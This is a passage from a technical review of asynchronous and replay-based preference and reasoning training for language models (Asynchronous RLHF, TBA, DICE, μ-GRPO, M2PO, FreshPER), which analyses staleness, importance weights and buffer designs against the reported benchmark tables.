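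The paper describes the asynchronous chatbot run as about 40 per cent faster. Its table gives 213 minutes for the synchronous run and 154 for the asynchronous one, which is 1.38 times the speed but only 28 per cent less time. The main text gives 230 and 142 minutes, a saving of 38 per cent, but the measured step times agree better with the table. A synchronous step took 54 seconds, 21 for generation and 33 for training. An asynchronous step should have taken 33 seconds but took 39, because the two Python threads blocked each other and copying the new weights to the generation GPU took time.

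For the 2.8-billion-parameter summariser, the asynchronous run was 25 per cent faster at the same win rate and KL. Part of this gain comes from generating summaries with vLLM, since the synchronous run used the slower Transformers library. The Llama and Rho comparisons used vLLM in both runs, so they isolate the effect of running generation and training at the same time.

### Using spare time to train again

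When generation is slower than training, the training GPUs sit idle. One way to use them is to train several times on each batch. Noukhovitch and colleagues tried one, two and three updates per batch of summaries, a number called the replay ratio.

With the 410-million and 1-billion-parameter policies, reusing samples for more updates gave a higher win rate for the same number of generated samples. But at all three policy sizes, the extra updates also made the policy drift further, and the KL divergence was higher at a given win rate.

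The experiment didn't hold the total number of updates constant, so it can't show whether a repeated sample is as good as a new one. It also doesn't rule out that a higher learning rate could have extracted more from each sample in a single update.

When training is slower than generation, the generation GPU has time to generate four responses per prompt instead of two, and online DPO trains only on the best and worst of them. The reward gap within these pairs was about twice as large as with two responses. Random variation alone nearly explains this increase, because for normally distributed rewards the expected gap between best and worst is 1.13 standard deviations with two responses and 2.06 with four.

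With half the learning rate and half the steps, the policies reached the same win rate in just over half the time. Generating four responses over half the steps produces as many responses as before, so the method reduces training but not generation. Half of the responses are never used to compute the gradient. The policies again ended at a higher KL divergence, though the difference was smaller for larger policies.

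### Staleness and the learning rate

Counting staleness in updates ignores how far each update moves the policy. Thirty tiny updates may change it less than three large ones. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Staleness-Learning Rate Scaling Laws for Asynchronous RLHF*, combine the two. Let S be the number of updates between copies of the weights to the generator, which is the same quantity as N above, and let η be the learning rate. If no update direction is longer than G, the policy can move at most S·η·G away from the generator before the next copy. Assuming that the policy's behaviour changes smoothly with its weights, the error in the gradient is at most

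C · S · η · G

for some constant C. Keeping this error below a fixed limit means keeping S·η below a limit, so the highest stable learning rate should be proportional to 1/S.

Song and colleagues tested the rule by training Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on mathematics with GRPO. The answers have known solutions, which rules out reward-model errors as the cause of a failure. A run has collapsed when its reward falls to zero and stays there. The table gives the step at which this happened:

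| Learning rate | S = 8 | S = 16 | S = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10⁻⁷ | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁷ | stable | 160 | 160 |
| 1 × 10⁻⁷ | stable | stable | 320 |

A learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁷ was stable with S = 8, but doubling S to 16 required halving the rate to 1 × 10⁻⁷. Halving it again for S = 32 gives 0.5 × 10⁻⁷, and the 3-billion-parameter model was stable at that rate. It was also stable at 0.8 × 10⁻⁷, so halving the rate each time S doubles gives a somewhat lower rate than necessary when the starting rate is known to be stable but not known to be the highest stable rate.

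The results show fairly clearly that older samples need a lower learning rate, but the grid is too coarse to establish the exact law. A limit on S·η anywhere between 2.6 × 10⁻⁶ and 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ fits all the results, but so does a maximum learning rate that falls as S^−p, for any p between about 0.5 and 1.3. Most of the settings also have only one seed.

In every run that collapsed, the step of collapse multiplied by the learning rate was 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, whatever the value of S. Staleness seems to determine whether a run collapses, while the learning rate affects how soon it does. The run with a learning rate of 0.8 × 10⁻⁷ continued for about 1,400 steps without trouble, although the same formula would predict collapse after 400. Song and colleagues explain that stale samples give successive updates a shared error, which moves the policy steadily in one direction, whereas the updates in a stable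 run mostly cancel out. Gradients in the collapsing runs did point in similar directions, but they have not measured the shared error directly yet.

The numerical limits don't apply to other training set-ups. For Qwen3 8B on a different dataset, the product of collapse step and learning rate was about twice as large. Noukhovitch and colleagues started their summarisation runs at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶. At N = 64, this gives an S·η about 60 times the level at which GRPO collapsed, but online DPO still learned. The loss, reward and response length all differ between the two experiments, so it is hard to tell which one explains the gap.

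If the rule holds, it also limits how much time longer delays can save. A learning rate proportional to 1/S lets the policy move only a fixed distance between copies, so copying the weights half as often about doubles the steps needed to make the same progress. Allowing one update of staleness removes most of the idle time, and allowing more helps much less.

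## Trajectory Balance and other preference tuning from stored responses

Asynchronous RLHF trains on each batch once, soon after generating it. Other methods keep responses or preference pairs for longer. This is called replay, but the term covers three different practices. A method may train on a sample more than once, which reduces the amount of generation needed. It may keep training on trusted older data while the policy labels its own new data. Or its buffer may do little more than delay the samples, as SAPO's probably does.

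Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues (2025) chose the loss in *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (TBA) for use with a replay buffer. In principle, TBA leads to the same final policy whichever model wrote the stored responses.

### A squared loss from the optimal policy

Like DPO, TBA starts from the exact solution of the penalised reward problem, which can be written as

r(x, y)/β − log(π_opt(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) = log Z(x)

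The right-hand side doesn't depend on the response y, so the left-hand side must have the same value for every response to a prompt. Let d(y) be the left-hand side with the current policy in place of the optimal one. The trajectory balance loss is the squared error

(log Z(x) − d(y))²

DPO removes the unknown Z by subtracting one response from another. TBA estimates log Z instead, as the average of d over K responses to the same prompt. With d_avg for this average, the loss for the prompt becomes

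(1/K) · Σᵢ (d_avg − dᵢ)²

This is the variance of d among the K responses. A gradient step raises the log-probability of response i in proportion to dᵢ − d_avg. dᵢ is larger when the response has a high reward and smaller when its probability has already risen above the reference.

Take a prompt with three possible responses and β = 1. The table follows d from the start of training, where the policy equals the reference, to the optimum, and adds a policy that has gone too far:

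| Response | Reward | Reference probability | d at the start | Optimal probability | d at the optimum | Probability after overshooting | d after overshooting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.18 | 1.03 | 0.05 | 2.30 |
| B | 1 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.29 | 1.03 | 0.15 | 1.69 |
| C | 2 | 0.20 | 2 | 0.53 | 1.03 | 0.80 | 0.61 |

At the start, the average of d is 1, close to the true log Z of 1.03. Training pushes A down and C up by equal amounts and leaves B unchanged. At the optimum, all three values of d are equal and the push disappears. After the policy overshoots the optimum, the average is 1.54 and the value for C is well below it, so training lowers the probability of C even though C has the highest reward.

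If an old policy wrote all the stored responses and produced A nine times out of ten, errors on A count for more in the loss, but the same policy still makes every error zero. Imitating the stored responses would instead teach the policy to give A nine times out of ten. Unlike TOPR, TBA also doesn't require the probability of a response under the model that wrote it.

This guarantee requires the stored responses to cover everything the policy might produce. If the buffer held only A and B, the loss would be zero whenever A was 0.61 times as probable as B, whatever the probability of C. The policy must also be flexible enough to fit all the responses at once. A short training run with a real network meets neither condition fully, so the source of the samples still matters in practice.

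With only two responses, the loss reduces to

¼ · (m − (r₁ − r₂)/β)²

where m is the DPO margin. Apart from the factor of ¼, this is IPO's loss with the measured reward gap in place of a fixed target. It also shows how TBA treats stale bad responses. Suppose β = 0.05 and the rewards differ by 1, so that the target margin is 20, and suppose the better response keeps its original probability. When the worse one has fallen to a thousandth of its original probability, the push against it still has 65 per cent of its initial strength, almost the same as with DPO. By 10⁻¹³ the push has reversed, whereas DPO would still be pushing the response down.

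The Trajectory Balance loss comes from generative flow networks, which learn to produce objects with probabilities proportional to a reward. *Relative Trajectory Balance is equivalent to Trust-PCL* proves that a closely related loss is equivalent to an existing off-policy reinforcement learning method with a KL penalty.

### How TBA fills the buffer and draws from it

In the standard summarisation runs, three GPUs only generate and score responses, and a fourth trains the policy. Every ten updates, the generating GPUs receive the latest weights and add their new responses to the buffer. The buffer already holds 10,000 responses when training begins.

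Each update uses 20 responses to each of 8 prompts, or 160 samples. With probability m = 0.5, the algorithm draws from the responses that arrived at the last exchange, which are at most 19 updates old. Otherwise it draws from the whole buffer, where responses can be up to 255 updates old in a run of 256, and favours those with high rewards. Favouring high rewards would normally bias a policy-gradient method, but it doesn't change the optimum of the trajectory balance loss as long as the algorithm still sometimes samples the other responses.

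The number of times training uses each response depends on how fast the generating GPUs produce new ones, and the published settings don't determine it. TBA seems designed more to produce a surplus of responses than to reuse them. Bartoldson and colleagues stress that fast generation lets the policy train on unseen responses, and note that adding generating GPUs should make repeated prompts less likely.

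### Summaries compared with online DPO

The preference experiments use the summarisation task, Pythia models and baseline scores from Asynchronous RLHF, and the same gold reward model for evaluation. For the 410-million-parameter policy, the table compares TBA with methods that trained on fresh samples. Perplexity is a proxy for the KL divergence from the starting model, and lower is better.

| Method | Win rate | Perplexity |
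|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 82% | 1.13 |
| Online DPO | 85% | 1.13 |
| PPO | 86% | 1.14 |
| TBA | 86% | 1.13 |

TBA's leads of one point over online DPO and 0.01 in perplexity over PPO are better described as ties, though Bartoldson and colleagues say it dominates the other three methods. A tie is still a good result for a method that takes half its samples from a buffer, regardless of their age.

Across three model sizes, the best TBA runs reached higher win rates at a given perplexity than asynchronous online DPO, even when online DPO used its freshest samples. Noukhovitch and colleagues had found online DPO to be the most tolerant of stale samples. But the best TBA runs were picked from a wider search, which gives TBA an advantage unrelated to its loss or buffer. The online DPO runs vary only the age of the samples, while the TBA runs vary the number of updates from 256 to 825 and the number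 of generating machines from 2 to 7. Some of the largest model's TBA runs also use a slower schedule for β.

TBA also lowers β during training, from 1 to 0.05. In the standard run, β reaches 0.05 after 32 of the 256 updates. Bartoldson and colleagues sped up this decline because perplexity was low enough that they could let it rise in exchange for a higher win rate.

On four GPUs, TBA was about five times as fast as asynchronous online DPO, or 3.8 times as fast with the 2.8-billion-parameter model. Much of the difference comes from TBA training on fewer samples. It uses 40,960 in 256 updates, while the online DPO runs train on about 131,000. Asynchrony doesn't explain the difference, because both methods generate and train at the same time. Needing fewer samples to reach a good policy is an advantage, and it may come from comparing 20 responses per prompt instead of two, but the experiments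 don't separate that from the effect of the buffer.

### Does TBA benefit from its old samples?

The most direct evidence comes from varying m, the share of recent samples, with the smallest policy:

| Share of recent samples (m) | Win rate |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 67% |
| 0.5 | 82% |
| 0.6 | 80% |

Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that fresher samples are generally better, but that training still works with old ones if enough recent ones are included. The win rate drops 15 points when the share of recent samples falls from 0.5 to 0.4, which looks too sharp to be a smooth effect of age, particularly as the win rate also drops slightly when the share rises from 0.5 to 0.6. One run may have gone badly. The comparison also leaves out m = 1, which would show whether the old samples help at all.

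On school mathematics problems, with two runs per setting, accuracy was higher with a large share of recent samples and frequent weight exchanges. The chosen settings were m = 0.95 and an exchange every two updates, so 95 per cent of the draws were at most three updates old and little replay remained. Three runs of a shortened version scored 55.8, 53.9 and 54.1 per cent, an average lead of 1.8 points over asynchronous online DPO, but the spread between the runs is about as large as that lead.

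Older samples are more clearly useful in automated red-teaming, where a model learns to write prompts that make another model produce toxic text. In one pair of runs with a Llama model, enlarging the buffer from 130,000 to 150,000 samples and lowering m from 0.6 to 0.5 made the attacks more varied but less successful. The average distance between attacks rose from 0.35 to 0.37, while the success rate fell from 98.1 to 94.8 per cent. Both changes give old samples more influence, but because they were made together, the buffer's size may not be the cause.

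With a smaller GPT-2 attacker, increasing the number of GPUs from 4 to 64, nearly all used for generation, raised the success rate from 94.5 to 97.6 per cent and the distance from 0.42 to 0.49. Generating more responses had only a small and inconsistent effect on summaries. Bartoldson and colleagues explain that red-teaming uses a single prompt, so every new response adds to the same pool, and a larger pool is more likely to contain good attacks. In summarisation, extra generation mostly covers more prompts instead of finding better responses to each one.

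### DICE: keeping the original preferences in the mix

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024; not the SPIN team) use replay to protect data quality in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*. Their method, DICE, continues training a policy that has already been through DPO, without new external feedback. Such a policy has an implicit reward equal to β times the log-ratio between the policy and its reference.

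In each round, the policy generates 16 responses to every prompt. DICE subtracts a length penalty from each response's implicit reward, because that reward favours long answers, and then takes the highest- and lowest-scoring responses as the chosen and rejected pair. Without the penalty, the chosen responses in the first round would have been 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones on average. The policy then trains on 9,600 pairs for 300 steps, with the previous round's policy as the reference.

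On 500 of the generated pairs, the implicit reward's labels agreed with GPT-4o's 69.8 per cent of the time, compared with 62.4 per cent for a separate reward model trained on the same preferences. Because the labels are still far from perfect, DICE replaces a share γ of the generated pairs with pairs from UltraFeedback, the dataset used in the original DPO training.

The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and scores on Arena-Hard for two starting models. (A Mistral model judged Arena-Hard here, so these scores aren't comparable with the ones for TR-DPO.)

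| Share of original pairs (γ) | Zephyr 7B: AlpacaEval 2 | Zephyr 7B: Arena-Hard | Llama 3 8B: AlpacaEval 2 | Llama 3 8B: Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18.88 | 17.6 | 26.93 | 39.1 |
| 10% | not run | not run | 27.55 | 39.1 |
| 25% | 17.87 | 16.1 | 24.78 | 33.3 |
| 50% | 20.71 | 18.4 | 23.59 | 32.2 |
| 75% | 16.90 | 14.9 | 22.57 | 27.4 |
| 100% | 13.40 | 13.0 | 22.50 | 24.5 |

These figures are hard to reconcile with Chen and colleagues' claim that replay is critical to DICE. On Llama, the best mixture beats generated pairs alone by 0.6 points on one test and not at all on the other, and larger shares of old data clearly hurt performance. On Zephyr, replacing half the generated pairs with old data raises the two scores by 1.8 and 0.8 points, but replacing a quarter lowers both. On Arena-Hard, the 95 per cent confidence intervals for 0 and 50 per cent old data overlap almost completely.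 Nearly all of DICE's improvement comes from the generated pairs.

Replay may still help when the labels are bad. In the first round on Zephyr, replacing half the pairs with original ones raised the AlpacaEval score only from 18.88 to 19.03 with the length penalty, but from 13.32 to 15.92 without it. The average answer stayed the same length, so the original pairs didn't correct the bias towards length. They presumably diluted other labelling errors.

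The benefit on Zephyr also seems to come mostly in the second round. The score of 18.88 for generated pairs alone matches the first-round score, so the table seems to show the better of two rounds. If so, a second round without replay brought no improvement, while the half-and-half mixture rose from 19.03 to 20.71. One would expect this if errors build up as the policy labels data with a reward shaped by its own earlier labels. Replay didn't stop the build-up for long, as the score fell in a third round to 14.02 on Zephyr and from 27.55 to 20.61 on Llama.

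The limit on reusing preference pairs can differ greatly between models. Zephyr and Llama were trained further on only the original pairs, which they had already seen in their first DPO training, in rounds of 300 steps with the reference fixed. Zephyr's AlpacaEval score rose from 12.69 to 13.40 after one round, then fell to 4.96 after the second. Llama's score rose from 18.20 to 20.22 and then to 21.04.

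DICE makes no attempt to save generation. It keeps two responses out of every 16 and discards the rest.

A buffer can lose this protection over time. *SVSR* (Qian, Su and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to check and correct its own reasoning about images. Its buffer starts with pairs built from the fine-tuning data, and new pairs, written by the current policy and ranked by a stronger model, are added regularly. The reference model stays fixed. If the buffer removes its oldest pairs first, one of the options the paper describes, it loses the original pairs before any others. DICE keeps the share of original pairs constant in every round.

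### Old preference pairs in teams of models

*Improving LLM Collaboration via Multi-Agent Preference Learning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests the age of stored preferences more systematically, using two small language models trained to share a task. One might write a helper function and the other the main program, without seeing each other's work. A fixed scoring program compares two joint solutions and labels the better one.

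Two methods train the pair of models. MARLHF follows the classic RLHF recipe, with reinforcement learning on newly generated solutions. MADPO applies the DPO loss directly to the stored solutions, summing the log-probabilities of both models.

The data is tiny by the standards of preference learning. Each of four iterations collects 20 pairs and keeps the four with the best winning solutions. Liu and colleagues compared three buffers, all built from 80 pairs in total:

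- The offline buffer collects all 80 pairs before training and keeps the best 16.
- The online buffer adds four pairs per iteration and treats old and new ones equally.
- The decaying buffer also adds four per iteration, but multiplies the weight of older pairs by a factor λ for each iteration of age.

The table gives average scores over five runs, in per cent:

| Method | Buffer | Summaries | Coding | Tool use | Travel planning |
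|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | none | 22.9 | 50.0 | 12.8 | 66.2 |
| MARLHF | Offline | 70.9 | 46.4 | 7.5 | 63.6 |
| | Online | 76.0 | 59.7 | 14.8 | 69.8 |
| | Decaying | 86.3 | 61.0 | 22.7 | 70.5 |
| MADPO | Offline | 87.1 | 23.0 | 3.1 | 46.8 |
| | Online | 88.7 | 58.5 | 15.3 | 43.2 |
| | Decaying | 92.9 | 58.8 | 15.6 | 41.5 |

Collecting pairs during training made the largest difference in coding and tool use. With the offline buffer, both methods ended up worse than the untrained models on those tasks. The coding model rarely cooperates before training, so its first solutions contain few good examples. Liu and colleagues found that adding more of them to the offline dataset didn't help.

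The decaying buffer beat the online one in seven of eight comparisons, though by less than two points in four of them. Liu and colleagues tuned λ, which favours the decaying buffer. The test sets are also small, with 16 problems for coding, 40 for tool use and 22 for travel planning. One coding problem is worth up to 6.25 points in a single run, so a difference of about a point in coding means little even after averaging over five runs.

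A further experiment isolated the effect of delay by training the models only on pairs from k iterations earlier. As k increased, both methods got worse at coding and tool use. Summarization scores stayed flat, which Liu and colleagues attribute to fast learning, since even early pairs contain many good summaries. In travel planning, MADPO improved with older data.

In that last result, older data only limited the damage from a collapse in training. MADPO's training collapses partway through on travel planning, so the earlier policies wrote better plans than the later ones. All three MADPO scores on this task are still about 20 points or more below the untrained models' score.

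In all four tasks, the effect of a pair's age depends on the quality of the policy that wrote it, so old pairs are worse than new ones when the policy has since improved and better when it has deteriorated. The experiments in Asynchronous RLHF also mix the effects of age and policy quality, but their policy started out as a competent summariser, so its old samples were less likely to be poor.

MARLHF and MADPO also differ in how much old data they can use. The best λ was above 0.5 for MARLHF on every task, but between 0 and 0.2 for MADPO on most tasks. The chosen values were 0.8 for MARLHF and 0.2 for MADPO. With λ at 0.8, the newest pairs have about 34 per cent of the total weight by the fourth iteration and the oldest have 17 per cent. With λ at 0.2, the newest have 80 per cent and the oldest less than 1 per cent, which is close to having no replay.

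Liu and colleagues suggest that a reward model needs variety, while MADPO needs a high concentration of good solutions. This is plausible because the two methods use stored pairs differently. A comparison between two mediocre solutions is still a correct example for a reward model, and the policy then trains on fresh solutions. The DPO loss directly changes the probabilities of the stored solutions, so an update on the same pair trains the policy to choose between two solutions that a better policy would no longer write.

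## Replay in reasoning training: how often a scored answer can be reused

Reusing old samples is easier to study in reasoning training than in preference learning. A program checks each answer against a known solution, so researchers don't have to collect labels and can run larger, more controlled comparisons.

Some of their findings should carry over to preference learning, because the policy drifts away from its stored responses in the same way and RLHF can use the same algorithms with a reward model in place of the checker. The main difference is that a reward model makes more mistakes than a checker, which is almost always right, and each reuse of a wrongly scored response trains the policy on the same mistake again. Also, DPO's loss, unlike GRPO's, needs no correction for the policy that generated the responses.

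### Four rounds of generation instead of a thousand

Standard GRPO generates new answers about every four updates. In *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, Tian, Xie and Wei (2026) extended this interval to up to 4,096 updates with a modified version called μ-GRPO. Each run in the table trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 4,096 updates on about a million answers, using every answer once. Accuracy is the average over five mathematics tests.

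| Updates between rounds of generation | Rounds | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,024 | 47.7 |
| 512 | 8 | 47.3 |
| 1,024 | 4 | 48.0 |
| 2,048 | 2 | 46.1 |
| 4,096 | 1 | 45.7 |

Using answers up to 1,024 updates old did no visible harm. Beyond that, the average score fell by about two points. Between 1,024 and 4,096 updates, scores fell by 10 points on AMC 2024 and 5.5 on AIME 2024, but rose by 3.8 on AMC 2023. These tests have only a few dozen problems each, and the table seems to show one run per setting. Each score also comes from the best of about 20 checkpoints, chosen on the same tests, so a run that got worse near the end would keep its earlier, higher score.

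In a second experiment, Tian and colleagues generated eight answers to each of about 40,000 problems and made a single pass over them. Small batches gave 1,259 updates and an accuracy of 44.2 per cent. Batches eight times as large gave 157 updates and 41.9 per cent, although their answers were much less stale when training used them. The benefit of more updates evidently outweighed the harm from staleness. But if the learning rate was the same in both runs, as it was in the main experiments, the run with large batches may have stopped too early. Neither experiment used an answer twice, so they measure the effect of staleness rather than reuse.

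What μ-GRPO saves is time. Generation and training run on the same GPUs, and switching between them four times is much quicker than switching 1,024 times. The column headings give the number of updates between rounds of generation:

| Model | GRPO, 4 | GRPO, 1,024 | μ-GRPO, 1,024 | Hours, GRPO, 4 | Hours, μ-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 22.6 | 18.3 | 22.9 | 22.7 | 18.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 47.3 | 41.8 | 48.0 | 23.7 | 18.1 |
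| Qwen3 1.7B | 29.5 | 25.5 | 29.7 | 20.5 | 12.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 50.3 | 41.2 | 48.2 | 58.2 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 66.1 | 60.2 | 68.6 | 61.9 | 51.3 |

μ-GRPO was 1.5 times as fast on average. The largest speed-up was on Qwen3 8B, the only model on which it was less accurate than standard GRPO.

### Weights for answers from an older policy

Unmodified GRPO lost between 4 and 9 points when the interval grew to 1,024 updates. To see why, consider what a policy-gradient update needs. It should average over the answers that the current policy would give, but stored answers come in the proportions of an older policy. Importance weights correct the proportions:

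w(y) = π(y|x)/π_old(y|x)

Suppose the old policy gave answer A 80 per cent of the time and B 20 per cent, and the current policy gives them 40 and 60 per cent of the time. The weights are 0.5 and 3. Among 100 stored answers, the 80 As then count as 40 and the 20 Bs as 60, which is the current mix. The price is noise, because only 20 answers now supply most of the weight. A standard measure of this loss is the effective sample size,

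n/(1 + variance of w)

In the example the variance is 1, so the 100 stored answers are worth about 50 new ones.

The weight of a whole answer is the product of the ratios of its tokens, and over a long answer even tiny changes multiply:

| Ratio for every token | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 8,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.0003 |
| 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.00004 | 1 × 10⁻³⁵ |
| 1.01 | 2.7 | 21,000 | 4 × 10³⁴ |

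Real per-token ratios lie on both sides of 1, so they partly cancel. But if their logarithms vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, a change of one standard deviation multiplies or divides the weight of a 1,000-token answer by about 24. For a 128-token summary, like those in the asynchronous RLHF experiments, the factor is about 3. Short responses are therefore much easier to correct than long chains of reasoning.

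GRPO avoids the product by weighting each token with its own ratio, usually clipped at 0.8 and 1.2. This limits the noise but doesn't account for how improbable the preceding text has become.

### Good progress, then collapse

Zheng, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *Prosperity Before Collapse*, trained six models with GRPO on answers at least 256 updates old, again using each answer once. Average accuracy over eight tests was 2.6 to 10.6 points lower than with fresh answers. Without clipping, the policy learned much more from the same stale answers, sometimes as much as from fresh ones, and then collapsed.

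The stale answers therefore still contained useful information, which clipping had discarded. Clipping affected only 1.22 per cent of tokens on the largest model, but it disproportionately affected words where the policy was uncertain. Frequently clipped words included "First", "Thus" and "verify", which often begin a new step in an argument.

Zheng and colleagues' remedy, M2PO, averages the squared logarithm of the ratios over a batch and drops the most extreme tokens until the average is at most 0.04. That corresponds to a typical ratio of about 0.82 or 1.22, close to GRPO's usual limits, but individual tokens may fall outside that range as long as the average stays within its limit. With answers 256 updates old, M2PO came within half a point of GRPO trained on fresh answers for one model and beat it for the other five. This doesn't show that stale answers are as good as fresh ones, because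 the comparison changes the algorithm as well as the data.

*Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026) reports runs in which all seeds followed nearly identical curves and then collapsed in the same batch of answers. Close agreement between seeds therefore does not show that training is safe to continue.

Tian and colleagues traced the collapse to ordinary tokens in below-average answers that came after a token whose probability had fallen to less than a ten-thousandth of its original value. Leaving these later tokens out of the update prevented the collapse, but leaving out the tokens whose probability had fallen didn't.

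Suppose a wrong answer begins with a word that is now 10,000 times less likely than when the policy wrote it, and that the next word is as likely as before, given the first. The correct weight for the gradient at the second word is about 0.0001, but GRPO gives it a weight of 1. The policy keeps receiving full-strength updates on a continuation it would almost never reach. μ-GRPO removes such answers:

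1. The policy writes eight answers to each of 32,768 problems and stores the log-probability of every token.
2. The system unloads the generation software, and the policy trains for 1,024 updates on the stored answers.
3. At each update, the algorithm skips any below-average answer that contains a token with a ratio under 0.0001.
4. It clips the remaining ratios to a range of 0 to 5 instead of 0.8 to 1.2.
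5. The updated policy writes the next set of answers.

On Qwen2.5-Math, the third step removed 15 per cent of tokens in the first round and less than 0.4 per cent in later rounds. The relaxed clipping still helped, since removing its upper limit of 5 lowered accuracy from 48.0 to 43.6 per cent.

This may not be the best safeguard. In the same experiments, M2PO reached 50.1 per cent on Qwen3 8B, nearly two points more than μ-GRPO, but took almost twice as long. The method in *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) directly accounts for the preceding tokens and beat M2PO by 1.4 points in the paper's more off-policy test.

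### A buffer with an age limit

Current practice in reinforcement learning for language models is almost entirely on-policy, which Yang and colleagues call simple but data-inefficient. Yoo, Park and colleagues try to recover some of the lost value in *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO*. Their buffer favours answers with a large advantage, the reward after GRPO has normalised it within the group. If one of eight answers is correct, its advantage is 2.65 and that of each wrong answer is −0.38. If four are correct, all eight have an advantage of 1 or −1. The buffer stores answers individually and draws them as in prioritized replay, with a probability proportional to |A|^0.5, where A is the advantage. The lone correct answer comes up about 2.6 times as often as each wrong one. At every training step:

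1. The policy generates new answers, and the algorithm discards groups that are all correct or all wrong, since their advantages are zero.
2. It draws half as many stored answers as there are new ones.
3. The policy trains on all the new answers and the stored ones together.
4. The new answers enter the buffer, and answers more than ten steps old leave it.

Once the buffer is running, training uses each answer about 1.5 times on average. The experiments compare this design with two forms of naive replay, which have the same age limit and batch size but draw the whole batch from a single pool of old and new answers. They also store whole groups, choosing them either uniformly or by the spread of their rewards. The table gives average accuracy over five tests, with standard deviations over three seeds:

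| Model | GRPO | Naive, uniform | Naive, by spread | Advantage-prioritized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 11.18 ± 0.19 | 11.30 ± 0.17 | 11.43 ± 0.38 | 11.79 ± 0.25 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 15.86 ± 0.10 | 15.77 ± 0.41 | 15.80 ± 0.40 | 16.46 ± 0.18 |
| Qwen3 4B | 27.77 ± 0.98 | 26.94 ± 1.70 | 25.95 ± 0.86 | 29.43 ± 2.25 |

The largest gain, 1.66 points on the 4B model, is the least certain because the standard error of the difference is about 1.4. The 0.6-point gains on the smaller models are several times their standard errors. At all three sizes, results varied more between seeds with prioritized replay than with GRPO. Three seeds are too few to measure spread well, but these results show no sign that replay made training more consistent.

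Keeping all the new answers seems essential for larger models. If a pool holds ten steps of old answers, only about one in eleven uniformly drawn answers is new, compared with two in three under the design above. When Yoo and colleagues kept the advantage priorities but drew from a single pool, the 4B model scored 23.5 per cent, compared with 26.7 for GRPO. Raising the age limit on old answers from 10 steps to 60 also reduced the 1.7B model's accuracy from 16.6 to 15.3 per cent, slightly below GRPO. Each of these ablations used one seed.

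One comparison comes close to a proper test of reuse. At equal training compute on the 4B model, replay scored 0.75 points higher than GRPO on four contest tests with 86 per cent as many training problems. The lead is small relative to the spread between seeds, but even a tie would mean that reuse had cut generation by about a seventh.

The method has not yet worked on a larger model, where a single 8B run with smaller batches showed no gain. No run went beyond 200 steps. A stored advantage also goes out of date. If the policy once solved a problem one time in eight and now solves it half the time, an advantage of 2.65 is too high for a correct answer, but recalculating it would take a new group of answers. Recorded preferences don't have this problem. Yoo and colleagues did not test replay with a learned reward model.

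### Priorities that fade with age

A fixed age limit treats an answer as fully usable until the day it expires. Ma, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning*, let priorities fade instead. Their method, FreshPER, is mainly for tasks that take several turns, such as answering questions with a search engine, where generating each attempt is particularly expensive. The priority of attempt i, with reward rᵢ, is

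pᵢ = (|rᵢ| + ε) · exp(−age/τ)

where ε is a small constant. The probability of drawing it is proportional to pᵢ^0.6. With the default τ of 500, the priority halves every 347 steps. An attempt ten steps old, which Yoo and colleagues would be about to delete, has lost only 2 per cent of its priority.

In each round, the policy produces new attempts and trains on them once. The algorithm then adds the attempts to the buffer with their rewards and original probabilities, recalculates every priority, and trains the policy on two more batches from the buffer. If all the batches are the same size, training uses each attempt about three times on average.

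The exponential comes from the effective sample size, which is at most n · exp(−KL), where KL is the divergence between the current policy and the old one. If the divergence grows in proportion to age, this limit falls exponentially. Ma and colleagues call this assumption heuristic. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the distance between policies, so samples from a steadily moving policy should lose value slowly at first and faster later.

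The table gives the best score each method reached during training. Standard prioritized replay uses the same rewards for its priorities but has no age term.

| Task | No replay | Standard prioritized replay | FreshPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with a search engine | 0.508 | 0.336 | 0.742 |
| AIME mathematics | 0.205 | 0.168 | 0.242 |
| Sokoban puzzle, simple | 0.493 | −0.907 | 2.304 |
| Sokoban puzzle, hard | −0.842 | −0.847 | −0.512 |
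| FrozenLake navigation, text | 0.297 | 0.281 | 0.305 |
| FrozenLake navigation, images | 0.270 | 0.250 | 0.630 |
| Geometry with diagrams | 0.475 | 0.447 | 0.481 |

Standard prioritized replay did worse than no replay on every task, and adding the age term reversed this. Both replay versions train equally often on stored attempts, so comparing them is more informative than comparing replay with no replay, because FreshPER makes extra updates and some of the replay runs also used tighter clipping and no KL penalty.

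The smaller differences may be noise. On FrozenLake with text, FreshPER scored 0.305 in the main results but 0.266 in an ablation at τ = 500, apparently the same setting. That gap is about five times FreshPER's lead over no replay.

The best rate of fading also depends on the task. On the simple Sokoban puzzle, the best score fell from 2.30 at τ = 500 to 1.50 at 1,000 and −0.90 at 1,500. FrozenLake with text scored highest at τ = 1,000. A single maximum age is therefore unlikely to suit every kind of training.

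When failed attempts score zero, this priority makes the buffer replay almost only successes. *ExGRPO* (2025) suggests that this can help weak models. It found that replay stabilised the training of a Llama 3.1 8B base model by letting it learn again from correct solutions it had found early by luck. The best share of replayed data was 50 per cent.

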